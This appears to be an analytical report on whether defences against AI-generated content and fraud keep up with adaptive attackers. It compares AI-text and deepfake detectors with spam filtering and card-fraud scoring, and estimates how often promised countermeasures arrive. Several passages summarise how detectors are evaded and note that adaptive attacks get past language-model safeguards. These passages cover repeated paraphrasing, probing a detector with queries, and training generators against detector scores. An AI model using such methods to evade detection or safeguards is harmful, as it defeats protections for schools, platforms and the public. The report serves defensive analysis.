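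Nakajima and Mizuno tried two ways of covering all 23 versions. Running 23 specialized detectors side by side caught nearly every rewrite, but 11.9% of the human abstracts also triggered at least one detector. A single detector trained on a mixture flagged only 0.8% of the human abstracts but missed 34% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Raising the cut-offs of the 23 detectors together worked better. False alarms fell to about the single detector's level, and the system missed about one in six Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

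Institutions need few false alarms because the penalties can be severe. In 2026 the AI conference NeurIPS used Pangram to screen one of its tracks and rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the submissions, without review. When Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram, it flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it missed 6.5% of the human abstracts rewritten by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those rewritten by Muse-Glimmer. Such rewrites are harder to classify than fully AI-written text, and Pangram has since retired the version they tested. Still, an author's chance of being caught could depend heavily on which model the author used.

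The limit is tighter on large platforms because they can tolerate only a low false positive rate. A platform that checks 100 million genuine posts a day and can review 10,000 false alarms needs a rate of at most 0.01%. If the total variation distance (TV) between genuine and generated posts is 0.5, no detector can catch more than about half of the generated posts at that rate, and a real one will probably catch fewer.

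### Attackers learn from the detector's answers

A detector that catches 90% of fakes lets one in ten through. If an attacker can test 20 altered versions of a fake, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. An attacker may need more attempts than this because altered versions of one fake resemble each other, but the attacker can also learn from each result.

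The survey *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) describes a detector that withstood paraphrasing until attackers could query it repeatedly and adjust the instructions they gave the paraphrasing model. Five queries were enough to evade most of the detectors that Sadasivan and colleagues tested.

An attacker can also use a detector's scores to train a generator. Rivera Soto and colleagues had three open models write pairs of texts, used Fast-DetectGPT to pick the more human-looking text in each pair, and trained the models to prefer it. The detector's AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.35. The AUC of a similar detector, Binoculars, fell from 0.66 to 0.34, even though it was not used in the training. Keeping a detector private therefore gives limited protection if attackers can train against a similar one.

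A detector that compared writing styles did much better. Its AUC was 0.97 before the attack and 0.96 afterwards, even when the researchers trained the models against it directly. But it had 100 samples of the original model's writing for comparison, which a defender who doesn't know which model an attacker used wouldn't have. The tool that imitated particular people did evade the style detector, so the detector made evasion harder but not impossible.

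### Editing and compression remove evidence

If a platform compresses every upload in the same way, the total variation distance (TV) between genuine and generated items can fall but cannot rise. The size of the fall depends on the cue, since compression can erase a faint pixel pattern but leave a misshapen hand visible. The platform can limit the loss by running its detector before compressing the file, but it cannot undo compression that happened before the upload.

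Changes made only to the fakes can make them easier or harder to detect. Pirogov and Artemev found that resizing face-swapped images made one well-known detector perform worse than guessing. Sadasivan and colleagues paraphrased AI-written news articles, which cut an older OpenAI detector's detection rate from 100% to 60% at a 1% false positive rate. In a related test of repeated paraphrasing, human raters scored 89% of the results highly for grammar and text quality and 70% highly for preserving the content.

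In the tests by Rivera Soto and colleagues, however, a style-transfer tool made text easier for Binoculars to detect, raising its AUC from 0.79 to 0.92, because the tool left its own traces. People can rely on editing to evade detection only if they can check the result.

### Failures that a better detector would not fix

Some defenses failed without attackers doing anything to defeat them. One sign of a nontechnical cause is an outcome that changed while the detector stayed about the same. Botometer stopped working on new accounts after Twitter raised the price of its data. Reuters reported that the share of Meta's Chinese ad revenue from scams and other banned content fell while a team worked on the problem and rose after Meta paused the work. OpenAI launched its text watermark after a law required marking, although rewriting the text could still remove it.

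User resistance and cost can also keep a workable defense out of use. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023) proposed a form of logging, in which an AI company searches its models' stored output for close matches to a given text. Sadasivan and colleagues cut the method's accuracy from 100% to below 60% by paraphrasing repeatedly, but it worked well after a single paraphrase. Only the company that runs the model can offer it, and that company would face the privacy problem that Aaronson raised and pay for a service that mostly benefits other people.

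If a platform had to repay victims, it would have a reason to ban advertisers at a lower probability of fraud than the 95% Meta reportedly requires. A lower cut-off would stop more fraud with the same software, but it would also lead to more wrongful bans.

### Laws, tendencies and choices

The mathematics shows that successful post-hoc detection depends on a gap that attackers can narrow, but it does not show that detection must fail. Most of the other causes are tendencies, and defenders have some control over several of them.

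| Cause of lost ground | Status | What a defender can change |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between human and generated content | The ceiling is a law; growing overlap is a tendency, and faster when someone aims for it | Collect more samples or a different kind of evidence |
| Uniform compression | A law that it cannot add evidence; the loss varies | Check files before compressing them |
| New generators | A tendency, with sudden failures at some releases | Test and retrain at each release |
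| Feedback to attackers | A tendency, stronger with free access | Limit queries and avoid returning exact scores |
| Few false alarms allowed | A trade-off for any imperfect detector | Send alarms to human reviewers instead of punishing automatically |
| Models with public weights | Permanent once copies spread | Nothing after release; the developer decides beforehand |
| Cost, user resistance and weak liability | Choices by companies, users and lawmakers | Little alone; laws and contracts can change the incentives |

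Collecting different kinds of evidence offers the most room to improve detection, because the ceiling applies to a particular kind of observation. A watermark changes the generator's distribution and so increases the total variation distance (TV), though the watermark theorem shows that a capable attacker can undo that increase. A signed record adds information that the words or pixels do not contain. Schnell, like Karr and colleagues, recommends looking at drafts and questioning the writer. Schnell adds that an instructor can base each question on the last answer, whereas a finished essay offers no new evidence.

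## Which defenses kept pace, and what did they have in common?

For more than twenty years, email providers and banks have faced attackers who adapt, and most people can still use email and pay by card without much trouble. Their defenses combine evidence about a message or payment with evidence about who is behind it, instead of depending on a single detector, and an attacker can't fake the second kind of evidence just by writing better.

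### Gates's forecast

In January 2004, Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told an audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos, "Two years from now, spam will be solved." CBS News' *Gates: Spam To Be Canned By 2006* describes three methods he had in mind. The first would require senders to solve a puzzle that only a person could solve. The second would give their computers a puzzle that took little effort for a few messages but was too expensive for a mass mailer. The third, which Gates expected to win in the long run, would let recipients set a charge for email from strangers and collect it only if the message was unwanted.

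A charge would have changed the economics of spam, which costs senders very little and recipients a lot. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide.

When the two years were up, CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target* quoted an email security executive who said the prediction had not come true. Digital Trends' *Update on Microsoft's Spam Solution Promise* was less certain, because modern filters had arguably made spam a much smaller part of users' lives. Datamation's *Gates Predicts Death of Spam* had reported a softer promise from a Microsoft spokesman in 2004, that spam would fall to "a very manageable level", which was closer to what happened.

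Spammers kept sending, and spam remained a large share of email from 2004 to 2025. The filtering company Brightmail put it at about 60% in January 2004, according to Datamation. Microsoft later put it at 97%, as Cluley notes in *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong*. Conversable Economist's *Email Spam Declines?* (2013) gives 80% to 90% for the years before 2012, when data from the security company Kaspersky showed a decline. Kaspersky (2026) reported 44.99% for 2025. These companies saw different customers' mail, so the figures don't form a single series.

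Much less spam reached people. In July 2015, Google's *The mail you want, not the spam you don't* (Somanchi, 2015) reported that spam made up less than 0.1% of the average Gmail inbox, and that less than 0.05% of wanted mail went to the spam folder. If 45% of incoming mail were spam, only about 55 of the 45,000 spam messages in every 100,000 could reach an inbox, so a provider would have to stop about 99.9% of spam to match the first figure. Google was reporting on its own product, and an average can hide users who get much more spam.

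### How email providers filter spam

A learned text filter estimates how much more common each word is in spam than in wanted mail. Suppose half of a user's incoming mail is spam, "prize" is 20 times as common in spam, and "claim" is 5 times as common. A simple filter multiplies these ratios, so the odds that a message with both words is spam are 100 to 1, a probability of about 99%. If the message also names the user's employer, and that name is 100 times as common in wanted mail, the odds fall back to even. Spammers learned to misspell suspicious words and add innocent ones, so providers could not rely on text alone.

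Providers also track the reputation of each server and domain that sends them mail. If recipients have often complained about a domain, its next message is likely to go to the spam folder regardless of content. A spammer can register a new domain, but providers distrust senders with no history.

Reputation is of little use if spammers can borrow someone else's name, and the original email system let anyone write any sender address. Three standards now make this harder:

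- With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- With DKIM, the sending server signs each message with a private key, and the receiver checks the signature against a public key that the domain's owner has published.
- DMARC checks that the domain in the visible "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM. It also lets the owner ask receivers to quarantine or reject messages that fail.

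A criminal can register a lookalike domain and pass all three checks, but that domain then earns its own bad reputation.

Sending limits make it harder to profit from hijacked accounts. If a provider allows 500 messages a day per account, a spammer needs 2,000 accounts to send a million a day. User reports shorten each campaign. If one in a thousand recipients clicks "report spam", a provider has ten reports after delivering 10,000 copies and can divert the rest. People can also move wanted mail out of the spam folder, which helps the provider identify its false alarms.

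Part of Gates's plan worked, since authentication helps identify senders. But no general system of charges for email emerged, and the filters that stop much of the spam were not among his three methods.

### AI-written spam and phishing

Spammers already use language models to write their messages. A study reported by Columbia Engineering classified 51% of spam in April 2025 as AI-generated, along with 14% of business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as a colleague or supplier. The attackers mainly used AI to fix errors and test different versions of a message, not to change their strategy. The study covered malicious mail that a security company had already detected, so these figures don't measure how much AI-written mail got past filters.

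Better writing does weaken some filters. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites research in which older systems based on fixed rules and features did much worse on emails that a language model had reworded. In the paper's own tests, two language models caught phishing (messages that try to trick people into giving up passwords or money) well but had trouble separating spam from valid mail. That distinction is partly a matter of taste, since one person may welcome a newsletter that another considers spam. Each user's reports therefore help providers more here than better text analysis would.

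Language models may be good at spotting targeted phishing. In *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 97.25% accurate on 381 emails and raised no false alarms. But even if all 381 emails had been genuine, the test would have been too small to rule out a false alarm rate as high as 0.8%, 16 times the upper limit Google reported for Gmail.

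Heiding and colleagues also tested the attack by emailing 101 volunteers. Messages that AI had researched and written had a click rate of 54%, the same as messages by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect among about 7,700 people at a university. Generic emails had a click rate of 3.9%, AI-personalized emails 10.0%, and those personalized by hand 24.2%. Having a model write the generic emails made little difference, so the gain came from personal details rather than better prose. Neither study tested whether ordinary filters would have stopped the emails.

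Czybik and colleagues spent about $0.03 per email on personalization. That is cheap for someone targeting a company's staff, but a billion messages would cost a mass mailer $30 million, or 15% of Rao and Reiley's estimate of the entire spam trade's yearly revenue. Attackers are therefore more likely to personalize selectively, where a few messages can do a lot of damage. Czybik and colleagues cite an industry estimate that spear phishing, in which each message is tailored to its recipient, makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. A low share of spam in the average inbox thus gives little assurance against spear phishing.

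### How banks score card payments

When someone pays by card, the shop's bank sends a request through the card network to the bank that issued the card. Within moments, that bank's software scores the risk of fraud from details such as the amount, shop, country and device, and compares the payment with the cardholder's habits. A £400 purchase of electronics may be normal for one customer but suspicious for another who bought lunch on a different continent an hour earlier. The bank can approve the payment, decline it or ask for more proof.

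Asking for proof is cheap, so banks can act on weak evidence. Let p be the probability of fraud, A the amount at risk, and C the cost of a check, including sales lost when honest customers give up. A check that reliably stops fraud is worthwhile when

p × A > C.

If a check costs £1, the bank should check a £200 purchase whenever the probability of fraud is above 0.5%. That threshold is far below the 95% at which Meta reportedly banned advertisers.

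Fraud is also very rare. About 15 in every 100,000 card payments in the European Economic Area were fraudulent in 2024, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025). At that rate, if software caught 90% of fraud and flagged 0.1% of honest payments, only about 12% of its alarms would be correct. That is good enough for a bank, because it can reasonably text about seven honest customers for every fraudulent payment it stops.

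Customers also correct the bank's mistakes. They can confirm a flagged payment within minutes, and they dispute fraudulent charges when they check their statements. Because they usually know whether they made a purchase, the bank gets far more reliable labels than a platform gets for hate speech or bots.

### Chips, codes and who pays

Scoring became more effective alongside changes to the cards. A magnetic stripe stores fixed data, so anyone who copies it can make a working card. A chip holds a secret key and computes a new code for each payment. The issuing bank can verify that code, and a thief who copies it can't reuse it.

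Chips required banks to replace their cards and shops to replace their terminals, and each side could wait for the other to spend money first. The card networks responded with a rule called the liability shift. If a criminal pays with a counterfeit copy of a chip card and the shop's terminal reads only stripes, the shop's side bears the loss. If the shop has a chip terminal but the bank issued a card without a chip, the bank bears it. The networks applied the rule to most US shops in October 2015.

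Card counterfeiting became a minor problem in countries that adopted chips. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the British banking industry's trade association, shows that losses from counterfeit cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025. It credits chips for a decline that began in 2008. Criminals still use copied British cards, mostly in countries without chip technology.

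A chip can't protect a purchase made by typing a card number into a website. EU rules therefore require two kinds of proof for many electronic payments, such as a password and a one-time code sent to the customer's phone. When the other party was outside the EEA, where these rules may not apply, the fraud rate for card payments was about 17 times the domestic rate. Foreign payments may also be riskier for other reasons, so the rules probably don't account for the whole difference.

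Criminals adapted by tricking customers into revealing their codes, then using them to shop online or add the victim's card to their own digital wallet. UK losses from online, phone and mail-order purchases fell from £506 million in 2018 to £361 million in 2023, then rose to £424 million in 2025. Since 2016, the average loss per case has fallen from £300 to £132, while the number of cases has more than doubled to 3.2 million.

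### Fraud per $100 spent

Total losses can rise simply because people use their cards more, so the industry also measures fraud as a share of spending.

| Cards issued in | Measured by | Earlier rate, per 100 spent | Latest rate, per 100 spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | UK Finance | 8.4p (2016) | 5.7p (2025) |
| All countries | Nilson Report | 6.61¢ (2021) | 6.43¢ (2024) |
| US | Nilson Report | 10.99¢ (2022) | 11.01¢ (2023) |
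| All countries except the US | Nilson Report | 5.40¢ (2022) | 5.08¢ (2023) |
| Australia | AusPayNet | 7.0¢ (2023) | 7.9¢ (2024) |

The organizations use different definitions, so the trend within each row is more reliable than a comparison of levels between countries that different organizations measured. The UK has the longest series, and its rate fell by about a third in nine years, although it was still 8.4p in 2019. The worldwide figures show a much smaller improvement over a shorter period. They come from *Card Fraud Losses Worldwide* (2024) by Nilson Report, an industry publication, and from its later press release, which Mammoth Times carried as *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026).

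Australia's card fraud rate rose. AusPayNet's *Fraud Statistics Jan - Dec 2024* attributes the rise to online fraud at overseas merchants, which reached $12.08 per $1,000 spent. A country can secure its own merchants and still lose money when its residents' card numbers are accepted by less secure merchants abroad.

According to Nilson Report, criminals are using AI here as well, to make near-exact copies of real shops' websites that collect card details. Nilson Report's *Darwinium Fights Cyber Fraud from Generative AI* describes a newer complication, AI agents that make purchases for cardholders. Banks that look for departures from a person's habits will have to learn what normal purchases by these agents look like.

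### Scams that victims authorize

A criminal who can't easily use a stolen card may instead persuade its owner to send money by bank transfer. UK losses from authorized scams rose from £421 million in 2020 to £576 million in 2025, while losses from unauthorized fraud, which includes card fraud, fell from £784 million to £703 million. Total losses therefore rose by about £75 million. That total is a better measure of what the public lost than card fraud alone, though these figures do not show that the same criminals switched methods.

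Banks have done better against scams that redirect a payment than against investment scams. When a criminal poses as a victim's lawyer and supplies new account details, the bank can check whether the account holder's name matches the intended recipient. Redirection scams, including impersonation of banks and police, fell from over half of authorized losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. In an investment scam, the money goes to the person the victim meant to pay, and the victim may ignore every warning. Victims can also take years to realize that the investment was fake, so the bank learns of the fraud too late to use that information against the same scheme.

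### Five conditions for success

Spam filtering and card-fraud detection shared five advantages:

1. The defender controls the channel, so messages or payments have to pass through its systems.
2. It gets fast and reliable feedback on its errors.
3. It can respond to suspicion cheaply, in a way that honest people can easily correct.
4. Someone who can improve the defense loses money or customers when it fails.
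5. Most attackers need a profit, so the defender can deter them by raising their costs without stopping every attempt.

Most of the weaker defenses lacked several of these:

| Defense | Control of the channel | Feedback on errors | Cheap response | Defender pays for misses | Attackers need profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filtering | Yes | Fast | Spam folder | Partly, if users leave | Mostly |
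| Card-fraud detection | Yes | Fast and reliable | Text message or code | Often | Yes |
| Scam-ad detection at Meta | Yes | Partial | Extra checks on advertisers | Little | Yes |
| Hate-speech moderation | Yes | Slow and disputed | Showing the post to fewer people | Little | Rarely |
| Bot detection by outside researchers | No | Rare | None | No | Sometimes |
| Detection of deepfakes on social media | Only for platforms | Often slow | Label or review | Little | Sometimes |
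| AI-text detection in schools | No | Rare | Conversation with the student | Little | No |

Control helps because it gives the defender more evidence. A bank sees the device and payment history, while a teacher may see only an essay. Control also lets the defender act before the harm is done. But control alone is not enough, as Meta's record on scam ads suggests.

The table can't establish that these conditions cause success, because it includes only two successes, and many other features they share would explain them just as well. Cases that differ in one condition but match on most of the others are more informative. They suggest that liability matters but is neither strictly necessary nor sufficient.

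Email providers generally don't have to compensate people for spam, but they improved their filters because users could leave and handling junk costs money. A business reason can therefore take the place of legal liability if the provider loses users or money when its defenses fail.

Payment rules offer a closer comparison. In 2023, fraud losses per $100 were about twice as high on US cards as on cards issued elsewhere. Nilson Report points out that no US regulation makes merchants use added security and that most don't take part in 3D Secure 2.0, a system for verifying online buyers. Yet US merchants already bear many of these losses, because they can lose both the goods and the payment. Skipping the extra security may still be rational. If an extra check drove away 2% of honest buyers and a shop earned $20 on each $100 sale, the check would cost it 40 cents per $100 of sales, far more than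 the average fraud loss of 11 cents. A business that is liable for fraud weighs the losses against the cost of prevention, and sometimes it tolerates the fraud.

Britain has also made banks liable for authorized scams. Since October 2024, they have had to refund most victims up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost, according to Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running*. The rule excludes payments to overseas accounts. Losses still rose 19% in 2025. It is too early to call the rule a failure, because the figures count losses when fraud is confirmed and so include some scams that began before the rule. The rule gave banks a stronger reason to stop these payments, but they still lacked reliable evidence about which ones to stop.

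The rule also leaves out the companies through which many scams reach their victims. UK Finance says 66% of authorized fraud begins online and wants technology companies to help pay. Its members would benefit from that, but one trial supports closer cooperation. When the association shared intelligence with a major platform, the platform's detection of fraudulent ads rose by 30%, even though the liability rules had not changed.

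### Late arrivals and tolerable losses

Both successful defenses took a long time to arrive. Google published its Gmail figures eleven years after Gates's forecast, though filters were already helping many users by 2006. The card industry had a technical standard for chips in the mid-1990s, about two decades before the liability shift reached most US shops. A decision that relied on either defense arriving within two years would have left people exposed for much longer than that.

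People can also tolerate some failure in these defenses. UK banks stopped about 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorized fraud in 2025. Victims of the rest almost always get their money back, and banks can treat those losses as a cost of doing business. Each failure also helps the defender recognize the next attempt.

Neither advantage applies to harms that can't be undone, such as an attack with a biological weapon. A defense that stops 99.9% of attempts would be excellent for email, where a failure means one unwanted message that a user can report. But if attackers made 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63%. When a single success could kill thousands of people, the defense has to work before there are any failures to learn from.

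## How often do promised technical defenses arrive on time?

Bill Gates expected an end to spam within two years, but email filters took much longer to come close. People who build railways or write school curricula are similarly overoptimistic about their own projects. One remedy is to base forecasts on how comparable projects turned out instead of on the plan.

### The outside view

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people forecast badly largely because they neglect the results of similar cases. Someone planning a project imagines each step going more or less as intended, and so allows too little time and money. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy.

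*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) recounts Kahneman's experience on a team writing a new high-school curriculum in Israel. The team's members estimated that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. When asked how similar teams had done, the team's curriculum expert said that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert saw no reason to think this team was better. The team finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

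The expert's first estimate took an inside view, based on the details of the project, and the second took an outside view, based on a reference class of similar projects. Reference-class forecasting is a procedure for taking the outside view. The forecaster picks a class of past projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution.

Flyvbjerg applied reference class forecasting to construction costs. Of 172 road projects, 80% had gone over budget by 32% or less. A planner who will accept a 20% risk of overspending should therefore add 32% to the estimate for a road. For rail, the same level of risk requires adding 57%.

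The method helps because the forecaster doesn't have to foresee what will go wrong. It also leaves less room for deliberate exaggeration, which Flyvbjerg considers as important as honest optimism. Cities competing for rail funding, for example, gain by understating costs. A developer that wants to release a model has a similar reason to overrate a promised defense.

Unfamiliar technologies are harder to place in a reference class. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls choosing a class partly an art and says the outside view can miss outcomes with no precedent.

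### How technology forecasts have fared

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that a later panel of experts judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of them. One of the four worst-rated forecasts was for a cheap and reasonably effective ground-based defense against ballistic missiles.

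Two later studies reached very different results. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) checked 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, 128 of them about technology. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) had experts judge 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. It also summarizes an earlier study by Fye and colleagues that drew on about 300 technology forecasts.

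| Forecasts | Number checked | Came true | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's list for 2000 | 100 | About 45% | Experts judged that the innovation had arrived |
| Technology, ten or more years ahead (Mullins) | 128 | 37% | It happened near the predicted date |
| Expert opinion on all subjects (Mullins) | 61 | 16% | It happened near the predicted date |
| Technology, up to ten years ahead (Fye and colleagues) | Part of about 300 | 38–39% | It happened near the predicted date |
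| Technology, more than ten years ahead (Fye and colleagues) | Part of about 300 | 14% | It happened near the predicted date |
| Military technology for 2020 (Kott and Perconti) | 81 | 76% on average | A tested or commercial system existed somewhere |

Much of the gap probably comes from the scoring. Mullins counts a forecast as "near" if it missed the actual date by no more than 30% of the forecast's time span, or three years either way for a ten-year forecast. A technology that arrived five years early on such a forecast counts as a miss, even though early arrival helps a developer waiting for a defense. Kott and Perconti gave partial credit and did not require any army to adopt the system, so their 76% roughly measures the first test of a promise, which is whether someone built the technology.

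Results in the military study also varied by subject. Forecasts about information technology averaged 87%, compared with 65% for weapons, vehicles and protection. Most countermeasures to AI are software, so this is a reason for optimism about building them. The 16% for expert opinion deserves less weight because nearly all of those forecasts came from one 1964 report.

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* warns against drawing strong conclusions from records of past forecasts. Many old forecasts are too vague to score, few forecasters stated how confident they were, and usually nobody recorded how accurate a simple guess would have been. A hit rate of 40% could be impressive if the questions were hard but poor if they were easy.

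### A decade of work on adversarial examples

In security, researchers have proposed defenses against adversarial examples for more than a decade. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it, such as a photo of a cat with tiny pixel changes that a model labels as guacamole. Other researchers have tested these defenses with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defense being tested.

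- In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they examined, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026).
- *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defenses from one leading conference. Seven merely made it harder for standard attacks to find the right pixel changes, and modified attacks could get around that.
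- Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got past all thirteen defenses they selected.

In total, 30 of 32 defenses failed or relied on a flaw that attackers could exploit, though their developers had usually reported good results. Carlini (2020) found in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that most of the thirteen teams had tried adaptive attacks on their own defenses, but these were too weak. Carlini partly blames incentives, since a researcher who spends six months on a defense and then breaks it has nothing to publish.

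The most durable defense, adversarial training, teaches a model to classify altered images correctly. Researchers often measure progress on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and let the attacker change each color value by at most 8 steps out of 255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues raised the best accuracy under attack from 71% to 74%. They predicted a ceiling near 90%, about the level they estimated for people, because some altered pictures no longer match their original labels. Reaching that ceiling with more computing alone would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

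*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) listed 75.28% as the best result among the models in a public catalog. That model classified 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model, so the protection also reduced everyday accuracy.

Progress has been slow despite extensive research. Waseda University's *New pages* reports that Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025. Waseda University had added 2,806 more by September 1, 2026.

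Defenses for language models have had similar problems. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that 12 well-known defenses failed fully or substantially under adaptive testing. Many researchers see progress because newer models are harder to attack, but *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that typical attacks have become harder while protection against the best attacks has barely improved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that attackers can still consistently get past the safeguards of leading AI systems, but that developers have greatly increased the effort it takes.

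Nobody promised to solve adversarial examples by a certain date, so this history can't show how often defenses arrive on time. It is relevant to the fourth test, whether a defense keeps working after attackers adapt, and these defenses have a poor record on that test.

### Twelve promises and four tests

The table scores promised countermeasures by what had happened by early December 2026. "Partly" means the defense covers only some products or regions, or works only under favorable conditions, such as on long, unedited text. "Not shown" means published evidence does not settle the matter. "Late" means the defense passed after its deadline.

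| Who promised, and when | Promised defense | Deadline | Built | Deployed | Worked in real use | Held up after attackers adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill Gates, January 2004 | An end to spam | January 2006 | Yes | Yes | Late | Late |
| DARPA, mid-2010s | Software to check images and video for tampering | None | Yes | Not shown | No | No |
| Facebook, 2019 | Deepfake detectors from a public contest | None | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
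| OpenAI, July 2023 | Better ways to trace AI text | None | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Seven US companies, July 2023 | Marks and checkers for AI images, video and audio | None | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| 20 companies, February 2024 | Protection from deceptive AI media in elections | 2024 elections | Yes | Partly | Partly | Not shown |
| Google, May 2024 | A watermark in Gemini's text | None | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
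| European Union, 2024 | Machine-readable marks on AI content | August 2, 2026 (December 2 for older systems) | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Four layers of safeguards against catastrophic misuse | None | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Mark Zuckerberg, April 2018 | AI that handles some of the nuance in hate speech | April 2028, not passed | Yes | Yes | Partly | Too early |
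| Meta, 2026 (reported plan) | Language models doing over 90% of reviews for some content | End of 2026, not passed | Yes | Partly | Partly | Too early |
| Signatories of the EU Code, June 2026 | Watermark detectors that work across companies | February 2, 2027, not passed | Too early | Too early | Too early | Too early |

Some of these scores are generous. Gates gets credit for filters that were not among his three methods. The EU set a legal duty, which is not quite a promise, but anyone planning in 2024 could have counted on it. Several marks score "partly" for real use because detectors can read them in unaltered content, although little published evidence shows how well they work in ordinary use.

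### From the table to a probability

Nine of the twelve promises either had no deadline or have passed it. One way to turn such a small record into a probability is Laplace's rule:

(successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2).

The rule starts by assuming that every success rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely. With no cases, it gives an estimate of 50%, and each new case moves the estimate toward the observed rate. The estimate never reaches 0% or 100%. After three failures in three cases, for example, it is 20%.

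How many of the nine promises arrived depends heavily on what "arrived" means. The lower estimate in each row includes only full passes, and the higher one also includes partial passes. Both include late passes.

| Meaning of "arrived" | Passed fully | Passed at least partly | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone built it | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 82–91% |
| The intended organizations deployed it | 2 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 27–73% |
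| It worked in real use | 1 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 18–73% |
| It held up after attackers adapted | 1 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 18–27% |

Engineers nearly always produced a prototype, but many prototypes were never deployed, and most of the rest stopped working once people adapted to them. Counting prototypes gives a success rate of over 80%, but for a developer who needs a defense that lasts, the rate is closer to 20%.

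These figures don't measure punctuality. Only three deadlines have passed, and none of the three defenses was fully working by its date, so Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of arriving on time. That estimate is very weak, because three misses in a row would still happen one time in eight if the true chance were 50%.

### Few cases and shared causes

Even without a deadline, only one of the nine cases was a full success. With so few cases, and the same starting assumption, the chance that a defense holds up could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 45%.

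The nine cases also overlap. Five concern marks or labels on AI content, and the same few companies are behind most of them. OpenAI's delay with text affects more than one row. If those five count as one case and the two deepfake-detection efforts as another, one of four cases succeeded and the estimate rises to 33%. Most of that rise comes from the higher success rate, one in four instead of one in nine. The rest comes from having fewer cases, which leaves the estimate closer to the rule's starting point of 50%.

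The selection of cases is affected by which promises people remember. People still quote Gates's forecast because it was wrong, while promises of defenses that arrived quietly are rarely famous. The table omits card chips because the liability shift set a date for changing who would pay for fraud, not a date by which chips would defeat it. Adding chips as a success raises the estimate to 25%. Removing Gates, whose row supplies the only full success, lowers it to 10%. A range of 10% to 33% is therefore a fairer summary than any single figure, but it covers only these choices, not the uncertainty from having so few cases.

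The choice of class can matter more than all of this. The hypothetical company with the voice-cloning model needed at least a 40% chance that the phone carriers' detector would arrive and work. Several classes could include that detector:

| Reference class | Held up after attackers adapted | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| Defenses against adversarial examples | At most 2 of 32 | 9% |
| The nine promises | 1 of 9 | 18% |
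| The two deepfake-detection efforts | 0 of 2 | 25% |
| Spam filtering and card-fraud detection | 2 of 2 | 75% |

Only the last class would justify the release. The company could argue that carriers, like banks, control the channel and can warn customers cheaply. A critic could answer that the detector still has to recognize a fake voice, and that carriers rarely learn which calls were fraudulent. The critic could also say that spam filtering and card security are in that class because they succeeded, so 75% is too high for a new project that only resembles them.

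*Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) says that a planner whose estimate differs from the outside view should have robust and clear evidence for the difference. For the carriers, that evidence might be a trial on real calls in which hired attackers could adapt. A good score on a laboratory dataset would not be enough, since many of the failed defenses against adversarial examples had one.

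### Does AI make the old rates too pessimistic?

Most of these cases began before AI could do much of the work of building a defense. General-purpose models have since become good at recognizing AI text without being trained specifically to detect it. Defenders who can build, test and retrain a detector in days instead of months might keep up with generators where earlier teams could not.

But engineers had already built nearly all of the nine defenses. If AI had completed every unfinished prototype, all nine would have been built, but still only two would have been fully deployed. AI would have to help with the later stages too. It could make deployment cheaper and shorten the time between a new attack and a fix, but it is less likely to persuade a company to adopt a watermark that its customers dislike.

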